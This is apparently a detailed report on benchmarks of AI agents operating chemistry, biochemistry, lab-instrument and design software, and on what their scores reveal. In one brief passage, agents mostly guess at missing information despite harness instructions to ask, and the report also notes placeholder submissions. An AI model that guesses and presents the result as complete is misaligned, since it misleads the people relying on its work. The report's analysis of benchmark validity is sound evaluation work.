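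Much of the chemistry happens before anyone uses the software. To draw a compound, a chemist has to know exactly which one it is, including which of two mirror-image forms. To study a protein, they have to choose a structure good enough for the question. To calculate an energy, they have to choose a method that is accurate enough but will finish in time. Before running an instrument, they have to decide whether the measurement can answer the question, and how to take and prepare the sample.

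### Redrawing a known molecule

ProSoftArena has ChemDraw tasks but no separate score for chemistry. *OSWorld-Science*, a benchmark from September 2026, reports one. Of its 146 tasks, 43 are in chemistry, including 21 in ChemDraw and 21 in ASKCOS, a program that suggests ways to make a molecule. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best chemistry score, about 44% with partial credit, compared with 73.7% across all fields.

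GPT-6 Astra scored 57.4% overall but only about 6% in chemistry. The chemistry score is probably weak evidence of what it knows about molecules, because OpenAI's models submitted 77 chemistry files that contained only placeholders. Typically, they wrote an empty template and then ran out of steps or tokens before filling it in.

One of Claude Opus 5's failures was more clearly a mistake in chemistry. It had to reconstruct the structure of archangiumide, a large ring-shaped molecule, and it connected all the atoms correctly but made a mistake in the stereochemistry. Stereochemistry is the arrangement of the atoms in space, which chemists show with wedged and dashed bonds. The checker gave it zero, which is strict but reasonable, because two molecules that differ only in stereochemistry can have quite different effects in the body.

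The agent had checked its work by converting the structure to another format and back, and by recalculating the formula. These checks started from its own reading of the wedges, so they couldn't reveal that the reading was wrong. A careful chemist would have compared each wedge with the original picture.

### Finding the water in a protein

*ScienceBoard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 169 tasks in six fields: biochemistry, algebra, theorem proving, maps, astronomy and scientific writing. The agent can click or type commands, and the benchmark classes 38 tasks as GUI, 33 as CLI and 98 as a combination. The 29 biochemistry tasks use ChimeraX, which can do nearly everything through either interface.

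In one task, the agent has to select all the water molecules in a structure and mark their centres with spheres of a given radius. The checker reads from ChimeraX which atoms are selected and where the spheres are, so rotating the protein doesn't affect the result. Other tasks include colouring every ligand (a smaller molecule bound to the protein) magenta, and entering an amino acid sequence so that AlphaFold can predict the protein's shape.

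A biochemist might mark the water molecules to see whether one of them bridges a drug and the protein, which could affect how tightly the drug binds. After running AlphaFold, they would check the prediction's confidence in the region they care about. The instructions in these examples require neither judgment. Five of the researchers wrote the tasks after studying tutorials and handbooks, which may be why many resemble exercises in using the program.

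The human baseline comes from college students, who read up on each field and studied the manuals beforehand. They passed 20 of the 29 biochemistry tasks. Someone who uses ChimeraX every week would presumably do better.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceCUA*, checked all 169 tasks and published a corrected version in November. They revised 37 tasks that had unclear instructions, wrong answers or checkers that rejected valid solutions, and removed one ChimeraX task. They also gave agents notes drawn from each program's manual and improved the notes through practice on separate tasks.

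| Who attempted the tasks | ChimeraX | Average of six fields | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 of 29 (38%) | 14.5% | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screenshots only | 20 of 29 (69%) | 14.6% | Original |
| GPT-5 | 18 of 29 (62%) | 24.2% | Original |
| College students | 20 of 29 (69%) | 60.3% | Original |
| Grok-4.6 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 37.5% | Corrected |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 51.4% | Corrected |
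| GPT-5.5 with improved notes | 24 of 28 (86%) | 65.8% | Corrected |

Agents now do at least as well as the students in ChimeraX, though the students took the uncorrected test. Some of the rise in agents' scores also comes from the set-up. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a text list of what was on the screen as well as screenshots. With screenshots alone, it passed only 12 of the original 29 tasks.

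Agents that run calculations show a similar gap between operating a program and doing research with it. In *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (2026), computational chemists who build such agents report that their first system, given little autonomy, succeeded on 99.6% of single calculations. They now use a newer system for whole studies, from idea to manuscript, but say these still need substantial human supervision.

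### An X-ray scan in eight steps

*LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight scientific instruments in a web browser. Two make measurements that chemists commonly need. X-ray diffraction identifies crystals from the angles at which they scatter X-rays, and energy-dispersive spectroscopy shows which elements are present. The others are four microscopes, a tool that cuts samples with a beam of ions, and an atom probe, which maps the atoms in a tiny needle of material.

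The benchmark divides the eight workflows into 96 subtasks. For X-ray diffraction, the agent selects a specimen from a menu, opens the doors to load it, turns on the instrument, sets the angle range, step size and scan rate, starts the scan and saves the result, but it doesn't have to say what the specimen is.

An agent can attempt either a single subtask, with the simulator already at the right stage, or the whole workflow from the beginning. The subtask scores below are averages over two attempts at each subtask. GPT-5.5 attempted each whole workflow ten times.

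| Simulated instrument | Subtasks | Human, single subtasks | GPT-5.5, single subtasks | GPT-5.5, whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-dispersive spectroscopy | 8 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe | 12 | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| X-ray diffraction | 8 | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| Scanning electron microscope | 12 | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| Scanning probe microscope | 14 | 86% | 79% | 0% |
| Focused ion beam | 20 | 80% | 65% | 0% |
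| Transmission electron microscope | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Light microscope | 12 | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | 92% | 73% | 26% |

The best system on single subtasks, the GTA1 agent framework running GPT-5.5, averaged 81%. These results date from June 2026, and current agents may do better.

Zou and colleagues attribute the low average for whole workflows to errors that accumulate over many steps. But one step that an agent can't do is enough to stop it from finishing. Each of the five workflows that scored zero includes at least one subtask that GPT-5.5 also failed both times when tested on it separately, such as centring the specimen in the transmission electron microscope.

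The X-ray diffraction results are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 finished the whole workflow in six of ten attempts, so it completed every step at least that often. But when each step was tested alone, it failed three of them in both attempts, including starting the scan, which takes one click. If its true success rate on each of those steps was 60%, the chance of failing all six attempts would be 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. The simulator may have a problem with jumping to the middle of a workflow or recording success, so the single-subtask scores could understate what the agent can do.

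For a real X-ray scan, someone has to grind the sample to a fine powder and pack it so that its surface is flat and at the right height. If the surface is 0.1 mm too high in an instrument with a radius of 200 mm, a peak at 30° shifts by about

2 × 0.1 × cos 15° / 200 ≈ 0.00097 radians, or 0.055°

Scans often take a reading every 0.02°, so this error spans nearly three steps and could affect a precise measurement of the crystal. The software would still run and save the scan normally.

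Powder left over from the previous sample can add peaks. An instrument's alignment drifts, so laboratories regularly measure a reference material whose peaks they know. In the simulator, the specimen in the chamber is always clean and always matches the one in the menu. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out calibration uncertainty, safety constraints and the ways real laboratory equipment fails. They recommend human supervision, restricted permissions and safety interlocks before anyone connects an agent to a physical instrument.

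An agent with these limits could still be useful. Many laboratories already have one person prepare and load samples and another run the control software. An agent that reliably ran the control software would save time on long series of routine scans, as long as someone else was responsible for the samples.

### What chemists say they do

O*NET, the US register of occupations, lists the duties of chemists. According to My Next Move's *Data sources for Chemists*, its current statements come from people in the job and date from 2023. The frequencies below are from the Voorhees Center's *19 2031.00 Chemists*, which uses O*NET's May 2022 release.

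| Duty | How often | Does a GUI task touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct quality control tests | Daily | Partly: LabOSBench covers setting up and running a measurement |
| Maintain instruments and troubleshoot malfunctions | Daily | Barely: LabOSBench includes routine alignment, but no faults |
| Prepare test solutions, compounds or reagents | More than weekly | No |
| Compile and analyze test information to judge efficiency or diagnose malfunctions | Daily | Barely: LabOSBench has agents open result windows, but not draw a conclusion |

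O*NET also lists analysing compounds by methods such as chromatography and spectroscopy, conferring with scientists and engineers about results, and writing reports. It doesn't list drawing structures as a separate duty, although chemists do it for many of their reports. ScienceBoard, OSWorld-Science and LabOSBench also leave out some of the field's main software, including ChemStation and Empower, which run chromatographs (instruments that separate mixtures) and process their data. O*NET includes both programs in its examples of software for chemists.

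The list describes an average chemist, and many chemists work in testing laboratories. A chemist who designs drugs spends more time on structures and models, so ChemDraw and ChimeraX tasks would cover more of that job. But even in drug design, someone has to make the compounds and check whether they match the drawn structures.

### Banana flavouring, on paper and in a flask

Isopentyl acetate is a simple compound that students often make in teaching laboratories. Drawing it in ChemDraw takes a minute. The chemist draws a branched five-carbon group and joins its unbranched end to an acetate group. ChemDraw can also produce the structure from the typed name, so someone who knew the command could do this without knowing any chemistry. A good checker would compare the connections between atoms, because unbranched pentyl acetate has the same formula (C₇H₁₄O₂) and molecular weight (130.19).

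The drawing doesn't determine how to make the compound. One route combines isopentyl alcohol with acetic acid, which gives the product and water. The reaction stops short of completion, at an equilibrium with a constant of about 4. If *x* is the fraction of the alcohol converted, equal amounts of the two ingredients give

*x*² / (1 − *x*)² = 4, so *x* ≈ 0.67

With twice as much acid as alcohol, the equation becomes *x*² / ((1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)) = 4, and *x* rises to about 0.85. Removing the water would raise it further. Acetic anhydride, a more reactive ingredient, takes the reaction nearly to completion but usually costs more. If the customer wants to sell the product as a natural flavouring, the chemist may have to use natural ingredients and an enzyme instead. The choice depends on price, scale, equipment and the customer's needs, but the correct drawing is the same for every route.

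Then the chemist has to find out what is in the flask. A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum shows peaks for the different kinds of hydrogen in a sample. The two hydrogens next to the oxygen give a peak at a chemical shift near 4.1 ppm in the product and near 3.7 ppm in leftover alcohol. If the areas of these peaks are in the ratio 85:15, about 85% of the alcohol has reacted.

A small extra peak near 3.9 could come from 2-methylbutyl acetate. This impurity forms when the starting alcohol contains a closely related alcohol, as alcohol from fermentation often does. It has the same formula and weight as the product, so checking either would not reveal it. The chemist has to recognise the peak and decide whether the impurity matters. It might be acceptable in a flavouring but not in a reference standard for other laboratories.

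When a person draws a molecule correctly, an employer can reasonably take it as weak evidence of other chemistry skills. Most people who can draw isopentyl acetate without help learned to on a chemistry course, where they probably also ran reactions and read spectra. But an illustrator at a scientific publisher might draw it perfectly without ever having made it.

An agent hasn't taken that course. It may have passed by typing the name into ChemDraw or by recalling a structure that appears many times in its training data. It may also know a lot about routes and spectra from the same data, but the drawing is almost no evidence either way. Failure is less informative too. A chemistry graduate who couldn't draw this molecule would probably struggle with its spectrum, but an agent may just have failed to navigate the program, as in the KiCad tasks. An employer would have to test the agent's choice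 of route and its reading of spectra directly, preferably with spectra from impure samples.

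## Digital design: image, video and 3D work

Design is harder to test than drawing molecules. Isopentyl acetate has only one correct structure, but a drinks company that uses it as a banana flavouring could choose from many good labels. Design briefs are also often vague, clients change their minds when they see a draft, and someone else may have to edit the file later.

### What clients ask for

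O*NET's *Graphic Designers* rates the importance of each duty out of 100. Entering information into a computer to create layouts scores 93, and choosing the type and the arrangement of pictures and text scores 90. Benchmarks can test much of this work. Preparing files for printing scores 86, conferring with clients about the layout 82, and researching the target audience 81. Revising sketches after discussing them with clients or supervisors and writing instructions for the people who assemble the final layouts both score 75. About half of the designers surveyed talked on the telephone every day.

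*GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 960 posts from four online image-editing communities. In the two communities where people ask others to edit their photographs, 99% and 100% of the requests named no tool, and none gave both a tool and a setting. A company's brief to a paid designer is probably more detailed, but designers also complain of vague requests. One participant in *Understanding Nonlinear Collaboration between Human and AI Agents* (2024) recalled clients who wanted the background turned into "a rainbow-infused black". Another asked for a new colour scheme but really wanted the important parts to stand out, and said that talking it over made the changes clearer.

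The professional designers interviewed for *Brief2Design* (2026) spent a substantial part of their early work figuring out what each brief left unsaid. One described combining the client's rules with sales consultants' information about the audience and any new selling points the client wanted to try. For *‘Talking about (my) Generation’*, Martin, O'Neill and Randall studied a small team at a packaging design company and concluded that talk was part of the creative process.

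### A colour change that someone can undo

Designers prefer non-destructive editing, which keeps the original image intact and stores each change separately. In Photoshop, they can put a colour change on an adjustment layer, which alters how the layers below look without altering their pixels.

Suppose a client wants a warmer portrait, and the designer adds 70 to the red value of every pixel. (Real colour tools are more complicated.) Red values run from 0 to 255. Two neighbouring pixels, on either side of a fold in a scarf, have values of 190 and 220. After the change both reach the maximum, so the fold nearly disappears. The client sees the proof and asks for half as much warmth.

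If the designer used an adjustment layer, the file still contains the original values. Changing the setting from 70 to 35 gives 225 and 255, and the fold is visible again. If the designer applied the change directly to the pixels, the file contains only 255 and 255. Subtracting 35 gives 220 and 220, and the fold is lost unless someone kept a copy of the original photograph.

The first proof looked the same either way, so comparing pictures would not reveal the problem, just as comparing shapes did not distinguish Anna's bracket from Ben's. A checker could instead open the layered file, switch off the adjustment layer and see whether the original photograph reappears.

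*PSBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists non-destructive editing among the things that make Photoshop difficult for agents. The benchmark has 600 human-annotated tasks at three levels of difficulty, taken from official tutorials and popular workflows, and its task files record which tasks involve layers. But the released scoring method doesn't check whether an edit is non-destructive. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, a language model compares the starting picture with the finished one and judges only the visible requirements, so a destructive edit would get the same score as a non-destructive one that looked the same.

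The best system that Zhang and colleagues tested, Agent S3, passed 18.09% of the difficult tasks. Yang and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that redraws a picture from a written instruction without opening Photoshop. It passed 86% or 96% of the hardest tasks, depending on which model judged the results, while the task authors' own results passed 93% or 97%. It passed only 64% or 76% of the easy tasks. More than half of the easy tasks specify a tool and its exact settings, whereas nearly all the hard ones describe only what the picture should look like.

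A redrawn image might satisfy a company that needs one picture for a social media post. But the image has no layers to adjust when the client asks for half as much warmth, and the model may have altered details that nobody mentioned. An agent with no Photoshop skills could therefore score high on PSBench's hard tasks.

PSBench also includes an experiment in which a model gives step-by-step advice while a beginner operates Photoshop. Beginners completed more tasks with this advice, and completed them faster. Models can apparently help someone edit a picture even when they can't make the edit themselves.

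### Editing video, or only exporting it

*CutVerse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 186 tasks in post-production, the editing that turns raw footage and images into a finished product. The tasks use seven programs, including Premiere Pro, After Effects and Photoshop, and agents may control them only by mouse and keyboard. Ten professional creators wrote the tasks and recorded their own work on each one. The recordings average about 19 steps, and the longest has 239.

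By the benchmark's own count, 84 of the 186 tasks involve opening projects, importing or exporting files, checking previews, or using AI image and video generators, rather than editing. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 89.0% on these categories and 45.1% on core editing, which covers timelines, effects, sound and masking (isolating part of a picture). Its overall score was 68.3%. The abstract gives a 36.0% success rate for existing agents, which matches the average of all five agents on core editing.

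In sound editing, Claude reached 92.9% of the intermediate milestones but finished 33.3% of the tasks. A nearly finished sequence might still be useful to an editor if finding the mistake took less time than starting again.

### When the client interrupts

In *DeskCraft* (June 2026), Wang, Xiong and colleagues try to include the client in their benchmark. Its 538 tasks cover five free creative programs (GIMP for image editing, Inkscape for vector graphics, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and Blender for 3D work), as well as office programs, a web browser and a code editor.

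In 386 standard tasks, the agent gets the whole instruction at the start. The first of three levels requires one simple operation, the second combines two to four, and the third requires more than 50 steps towards a finished product. Wang and colleagues took the long workflows from documentation and tutorials, so the tasks may leave out problems that practitioners know from experience. The researchers also say that some of the newly added professional programs have more simple tasks, while common applications have more of the harder ones. The benchmark therefore contains less long creative work than its description suggests.

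The other 152 tasks are interactive. DeskCraft sends the agent a user message when the agent asks a question, after a set number of steps, or when the agent announces that it is done. A task can combine these triggers, and tasks average between two and three user messages. Suppose an agent is editing a short advertisement, and the brief doesn't say which of two logos to use, so the agent has to ask. After 20 steps, the client interrupts to request a vertical version for phones. When the agent says it has finished, the client asks for quieter music.

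A language model, Kimi-K2.5, plays the user. It answers unexpected questions, but a script determines which goals it gives the agent and when. If the agent hasn't finished one stage when the next trigger fires, the simulated user moves on anyway. The score depends only on the final state of the files and programs, which a script checks.

| Agent | Standard tasks | Interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|
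| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 11.4% | 0.7% |

The two leading agents scored lower on interactive tasks, but Wang and colleagues built those tasks only from second- and third-level workflows, leaving out the easiest level. GPT-5.4 passed 40.7% of standard tasks at the second level and 9.5% at the third, so an equal mix of the two would give about 25%, slightly less than its interactive score. The same calculation for Kimi-K2.6 gives 31%, higher than its interactive score. Measuring the effect of interaction would require running the same tasks twice, once interactively and once with all the information supplied at the start.

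Both agents did best when the user gave a specific correction, worse when the user interrupted, and worst when they had to ask for missing information. Kimi's harness included instructions to ask precise questions if anything was ambiguous and not to pretend that the user had already answered. Agents mostly guessed anyway, as they did on ProSoftArena and OSWorld 2.0.

The interactive score is also a poor guide to how well models do design work. GPT-5.4 passed 81.8% of the interactive tasks in the word processor and 73.3% of the interactive operating system tasks. In Blender, GPT-5.4 passed 54.1% of the standard tasks and Kimi-K2.6 passed 67.6%, but neither passed any of the interactive tasks.

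Wang and colleagues raised Kimi-K2.6's limit from 100 steps to 300, and it completed only a few more tasks, none of them after step 200. Repeated attempts helped more. On a sample of interactive tasks, it passed 27.0% on the first attempt and 38.8% at least once in six attempts, but a client would have to know which of the six to accept.

These results are from the first half of 2026, and newer agents may well do better. The scripted client is a more lasting limitation. Wang and colleagues used it to make the test repeatable, but they acknowledge that it can't capture the unpredictability of real collaboration. A real client may discover what they want by looking at a draft, whereas DeskCraft's client requests the next scripted change regardless of the draft's quality.

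### Matching a finished picture

GoldiBench avoids vague briefs by giving the agent a picture to match. For each of the 500 tasks, a language model devises one to five operations on a starting image in GIMP, Inkscape, Blender or one of two photo editors. The program applies these operations to produce a target, and the agent has to edit the starting image to match the target very closely.

The score uses a standard measure of colour difference, Δ*E*:

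closeness = 1 − Δ*E*(result, target) / Δ*E*(start, target)

To pass, an agent needs a closeness of at least 0.75 and a remaining difference of no more than 4. If the original differs from the target by 12, the result must be within 3 of the target. An edit at half the correct strength fails, which is appropriate because the task tests how much to change a picture.

Yang and colleagues set each task in three forms. In the first, the agent gets the tools and settings but not the target. In the second, it gets the target and the tools and must find the settings. In the third, it gets only the target and a general list of available tools. Agents either clicked through the programs or wrote the settings as a list. Some tasks could not be done by clicking.

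| Given to the agent | Claude Opus 5.5, clicking | GPT-6.1, clicking | Claude Opus 5.5, writing | GPT-6.1, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and settings | 98.8% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Target and tools | 13.7% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| Target only | 8.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 13.4% |

In these November 2026 results, the agents could set a slider to any value they were given, but usually couldn't tell which value a picture needed. Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark that stated the values.

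Part of the problem is that both models almost always stopped after their first version, although when they wrote their settings they could see the resulting picture and revise it up to three times. When Yang and colleagues made them use all four attempts, Claude's pass rate with the target and tools rose from 13.4% to 29.8%, and GPT-6.1's from 19.0% to 50.4%. A retoucher would compare the result with the target without being told to, so it seems fair to count the early stop as a failure, but a firm could partly fix this by changing the harness.

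Reproduction tasks give every agent the same clear goal, and a script can score thousands of attempts without human judgement. They can test colour judgement as well as skill with the controls. They also resemble some real work, such as matching new product photographs to an existing catalogue or matching the colours of two film shots. In GoldiBench, the edits must also stay revisable, because the checker reads the saved settings from the project file and reapplies them to the original, so pasting in a copy of the target would fail.

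But the agent doesn't choose what to make. Suppose the drinks company wants a label that looks "fresh but grown-up". One designer might draw a banana leaf in two colours, while another might use only large type. Before choosing, they would think about who buys the drink, what the bottles next to it on the shelf look like, and whether the name is readable from two metres away. An agent told to "make this file match that one" is given the result of those decisions, so it could pass by copying the leaf without knowing why it was there.

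A reproduction test also marks other good answers as wrong. GoldiBench includes 160 real edits from a forum where photographers often edit the same raw file in different ways. If one photographer's version were the target, many of the others would fail. For nine models given the target and tools, pass rates were similar on the real edits (2.5%) and the generated ones (2.3%), so the generated tasks don't seem unusually hard. This comparison shows that the edits are about equally difficult to copy, but it doesn't show whether an agent could come up with a good one.

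One possible compromise is separate criteria for each picture. Adobe Research's *Teaching an AI Agent to Retouch Photos* (2026) uses a model to generate criteria and score the result against them, on the grounds that retouching is subjective. For the drinks label, the criteria might include a readable name and enough contrast, and both designers could meet them. A dull label that appealed to no buyers could also pass, unless the judge had good taste, and a model's taste would need checking against people's. ProSoftArena's creative tasks keep the open brief but have no success rate.

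### Asking people which design they prefer

For open briefs, the most direct approach is a blind comparison. The organisers give an agent and a professional designer the same brief, materials and chance to ask questions. Judges then see the two designs in random order, without knowing who made which, and choose the one they would accept. Neither design has to match a reference, so the agent can make its own choices. The result is also easy to understand, because it is how often judges prefer the agent's work to that of a designer with known experience.

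A good comparison would take hundreds of hours. If 100 briefs took a designer four hours each, and three judges spent ten minutes on each pair, the designers would need 400 hours and the judges 50. The margin of error on a 50% preference rate would still be about 10 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many briefs, or about 1,800 hours in total. The organisers could reuse the designers' work to test another agent, but they would have to repeat the judging. Using paid freelance projects could save some of the design time, because the human work already exists.

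One judge is not enough, even when a task has a right answer. In GoldiBench's human study, a single rater has so far judged 913 results against their targets without knowing where the results came from. The rater rejected three of the 15 results that were exact copies of their targets. People will probably disagree more about a label with no target, so the organisers should report how often the judges agree as well as which design won.

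The result also depends on who judges the work. Clients know which label they would pay for, but may not notice that its small type will blur when printed. Designers would notice, but might favour work that impresses other designers. The choice of human comparison matters as well, because an agent that beats a junior designer may still lose to the person the company would otherwise hire.

Judges who see only finished pictures would also miss the burned-in colour change. To test for it, the organisers could give each file to another designer with one new client request and time the revision. At 15 minutes per file, the 200 files from 100 briefs would take another 50 hours.

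## Whether scores reflect professional knowledge or skill with the interface

A success rate counts a failure the same way whether the agent lacked professional knowledge, didn't know the software or misclicked. For example, an agent that applies a colour change directly to a photograph's pixels may not know why retouchers avoid doing that. It may know why but not know that Photoshop has adjustment layers, or it may have aimed for the right icon and clicked the one beside it.

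An employer would want to know whether a low score reflects poor skill with the interface or a lack of professional knowledge, because the remedies differ. An agent that clicks inaccurately can use typed commands instead, and one that doesn't know the program may learn it from a manual, but missing professional knowledge is harder to make up for.

Suppose an agent passes a task only if it makes the right professional decisions, knows how the program carries them out, and operates the controls correctly. The probabilities of these might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for a good engineer with poor control, and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 for a poor engineer with good control. If the three are independent, both agents pass 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 29% of tasks. With perfect control, the good engineer would pass 72% and the poor one 32%.

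### Step lists, videos and chemical facts

One way to separate professional knowledge from skill with the interface is to give models the knowledge and measure how much their scores improve. In a separate experiment with *Workflow-GYM*, all six models received the experts' click-by-click procedures, which are enough to pass a task if followed exactly.

| Model | Without the steps | With the steps | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
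|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 18.2% | 30.5% | 12.2 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 28.3% | 10.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16.0% | 23.4% | 7.4 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.7% | 36.1% | 6.4 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8% | 12.1% | 4.3 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 33.4% | 2.8 | 4% |

A step list contains the expert's professional decisions as well as the menus to open, so this experiment can't separate professional knowledge from knowledge of the software. It does separate both from the ability to carry out the steps. Even when told exactly what to do, no model passed more than 36.1% of tasks. Models clicked in the wrong place, stopped early, skipped steps or replaced them with different ones.

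The gains are only a rough measure of missing knowledge. Seed and GPT-5.4 often gave up partway through a task, and the researchers think the list helped largely by keeping them going. Poor control of the software can also hide the value of knowledge. If an agent knows what to do on half the tasks and can carry out the steps 30% of the time, it scores 15%, and a perfect step list adds 15 points. If it could carry out the steps 90% of the time, the same list would add 45 points. As agents get better at operating programs, gaps in their knowledge should therefore lower their scores by more.

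The researchers also tried video on 100 of the tasks, placing frames from a demonstration among the written steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 35 tasks with the video and 28 with the text alone, and Seed passed 31 and 28. Each model had one attempt per task, so Seed's three extra tasks could easily be luck. The written steps already said what to do, so any real gain must come from showing how to do it. With text alone, a model might page through a calendar month by month, while with the video it picked the right control. The video helped most in programs such as JASP (statistics) and GeoGebra (geometry), where a task has essentially one correct sequence of clicks, and less in Blender and GIMP. When the screen stopped matching the video, the model tended to repeat the demonstrated clicks anyway.

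Before some ChemDraw tasks, *ProSoftArena* gave three models short "knowledge cards" with molecular formulas and the main structural constraints, but no help with operating the program. All three models improved, especially on the longer L2 tasks. Claude gained most and Qwen2.5-VL relatively little, which the researchers took as a sign that Qwen's main trouble was operating the program. That fits the arithmetic above, since an agent that can't draw a bond gains little from knowing where it belongs. The cards show only that some failures came from missing facts, and they don't test a chemist's judgement, since a chemist would look up a formula in seconds.

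In more ordinary programs, step lists can make almost no difference to pass rates. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, wrote out the menu paths and dialogs for 176 desktop tasks, such as adding three named tracks in the sound editor Audacity. With these lists, GPT-5.4 worked about 20% faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. The researchers examined 80 of its failed runs from the full benchmark and attributed 61% to mistakes in the sequence of operations and 39% to trouble finding controls. If many of those failures had come from not knowing the steps, the lists should have helped the model pass more than one extra task.

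### The same tasks without a screen

*A Decade in a Day* (2026) points out that most research on agents keeps the interface fixed and varies the agent. In their main experiment, from June 2026, Zhou and colleagues varied the interface. Their benchmark has 440 tasks in 18 programs, and each task has the same instruction, starting state and checker for GUI and CLI agents. GUI agents saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. CLI agents had to use a library of ready-made commands for each program and were not allowed to edit the files directly.

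| Agent | All 440 tasks | CAD and 3D | Visual design | Audio | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GUI | 59.1% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 73.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.5, CLI | 48.2% | 67.3% | 54.9% | 42.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.5, CLI with missing commands added | 69.3% | 73.5% | 66.7% | 81.6% | 41.7% |

These are the best agents of each kind. The 48.2% score reflected gaps in the command library more than GPT-5.5's ability. The library could reliably meet only 37.6% of the requirements the checkers tested, and the researchers traced 94% of a sample of failed CLI runs to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. They then had GPT-5.5 read the checkers' code and add what was missing, which raised its score to 69.3%.

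The extra commands were written with knowledge of how the tasks would be graded. The agent still had to do the work, but it had every command the tasks were expected to need. The researchers therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound for diagnosis, and a firm writing commands for unknown future tasks shouldn't expect to match it. Even with the extra commands, the agent did slightly worse on spreadsheets.

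Two tasks show that a failure may reveal little about an agent's knowledge. In one, agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Every GUI agent passed. Every CLI agent failed because the library had no reliable way to create the labels, though these agents presumably had the knowledge the task required. In the other, agents had to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. Every CLI agent passed, but the GUI agents ran out of steps after drawing part of it.

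The CAD and 3D column covers FreeCAD and CloudCompare, a program for 3D scans. Scores there are much higher with commands than with clicking, but the scores being compared come from different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 63.3% of these tasks by clicking, two tasks fewer than GPT-5.5 passed with the original commands.

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model, GPT-5.5, through OSWorld twice. Using commands and code, without seeing the screen, it passed 79.1% of tasks. With screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it passed 77.3% and took about twice as many steps. On the GIMP tasks, it passed 57.7% without seeing the screen and 42.3% with screenshots, mouse and keyboard. This suggests that Epoch AI's estimate was too low when it found that nearly half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no clicking. A good OSWorld score may therefore be weak evidence of an agent's ability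 to use a GUI.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ordering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of 343 tasks by clicking and 67.2% with commands and scripts, although the commands were more than four times as fast. GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% by clicking. The researchers had already removed programs unsuited to command-line work, which should have favoured commands and scripts.

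The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Wei and colleagues used checkers that read the exact state of the program, whereas Li and colleagues used a model as judge and told it to accept any route that achieved the user's aim. A script that got the substance right but left a setting unchanged might fail the first test and pass the second. *OpenComputer*'s original instructions would also help an agent that clicks. Zhou and colleagues, who took their tasks from it, describe the instructions as step-by-step and written for a GUI, and rewrote them for that reason.

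### SolidWorks commands measure in metres

An agent also has to learn a program's commands, which can be as unfamiliar as its menus. Ai and colleagues control CAD programs through the Component Object Model (COM), a Microsoft standard that lets one program operate another. A program that supports COM presents its contents as objects, such as a document, a sketch or a solid, each with properties to read and operations to call. The agent writes a Python script that opens a part, draws a sketch and extrudes it. A short script can replace dozens of clicks. After the script runs, the agent sees a screenshot and any error messages, and either revises the script or declares the task finished.

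But an engineer who knows that a bracket should be 6 mm thick can still get the command wrong. SolidWorks expects lengths in metres, so the script has to say 0.006, and the usual command for extruding a sketch takes more than 20 values in a fixed order. (The checker in ComCADBench rescales parts before comparing them, so it could miss a bracket 6 metres thick.)

When Ai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to model parts in SolidWorks by writing scripts, only 7% of the scripts ran without errors and 5% of the parts passed. With a few worked examples in the prompt, 74% of the same parts passed the same checker. Examples can teach some modelling as well as the commands, but a model that improves this much after seeing a few scripts probably knew most of the geometry already. The 5% score alone would then badly understate its knowledge.

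### A word processor nobody has seen before

A benchmark can also vary how familiar the program is. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSExpert-Eval, a test of 113 tasks. Some tasks use GIMP and LibreOffice, as OSWorld does, but combine more operations. Others use Tableau, a data visualisation program that agents rarely meet in training, or MiniWord, a word processor that the researchers designed with an odd layout and unusual icons. A third group requires precise actions such as tracing the outline of an object.

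The researchers then let an agent learn each program on its own. It explored the menus one branch at a time, recorded every sequence of actions that did something useful, and combined these into longer procedures. The table compares a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a system built on the same model after this exploration. Agent S3, running GPT-5, was among the strongest existing agents in the test.

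| Tasks | Agent S3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks in GIMP | 6% | 0% | 33% |
| Longer tasks in LibreOffice | 8% | 0% | 29% |
| Tableau | 3% | 0% | 25% |
| MiniWord | 2% | 0% | 37% |
| Precise actions in GIMP | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| Precise actions in LibreOffice | 10% | 10% | 26% |

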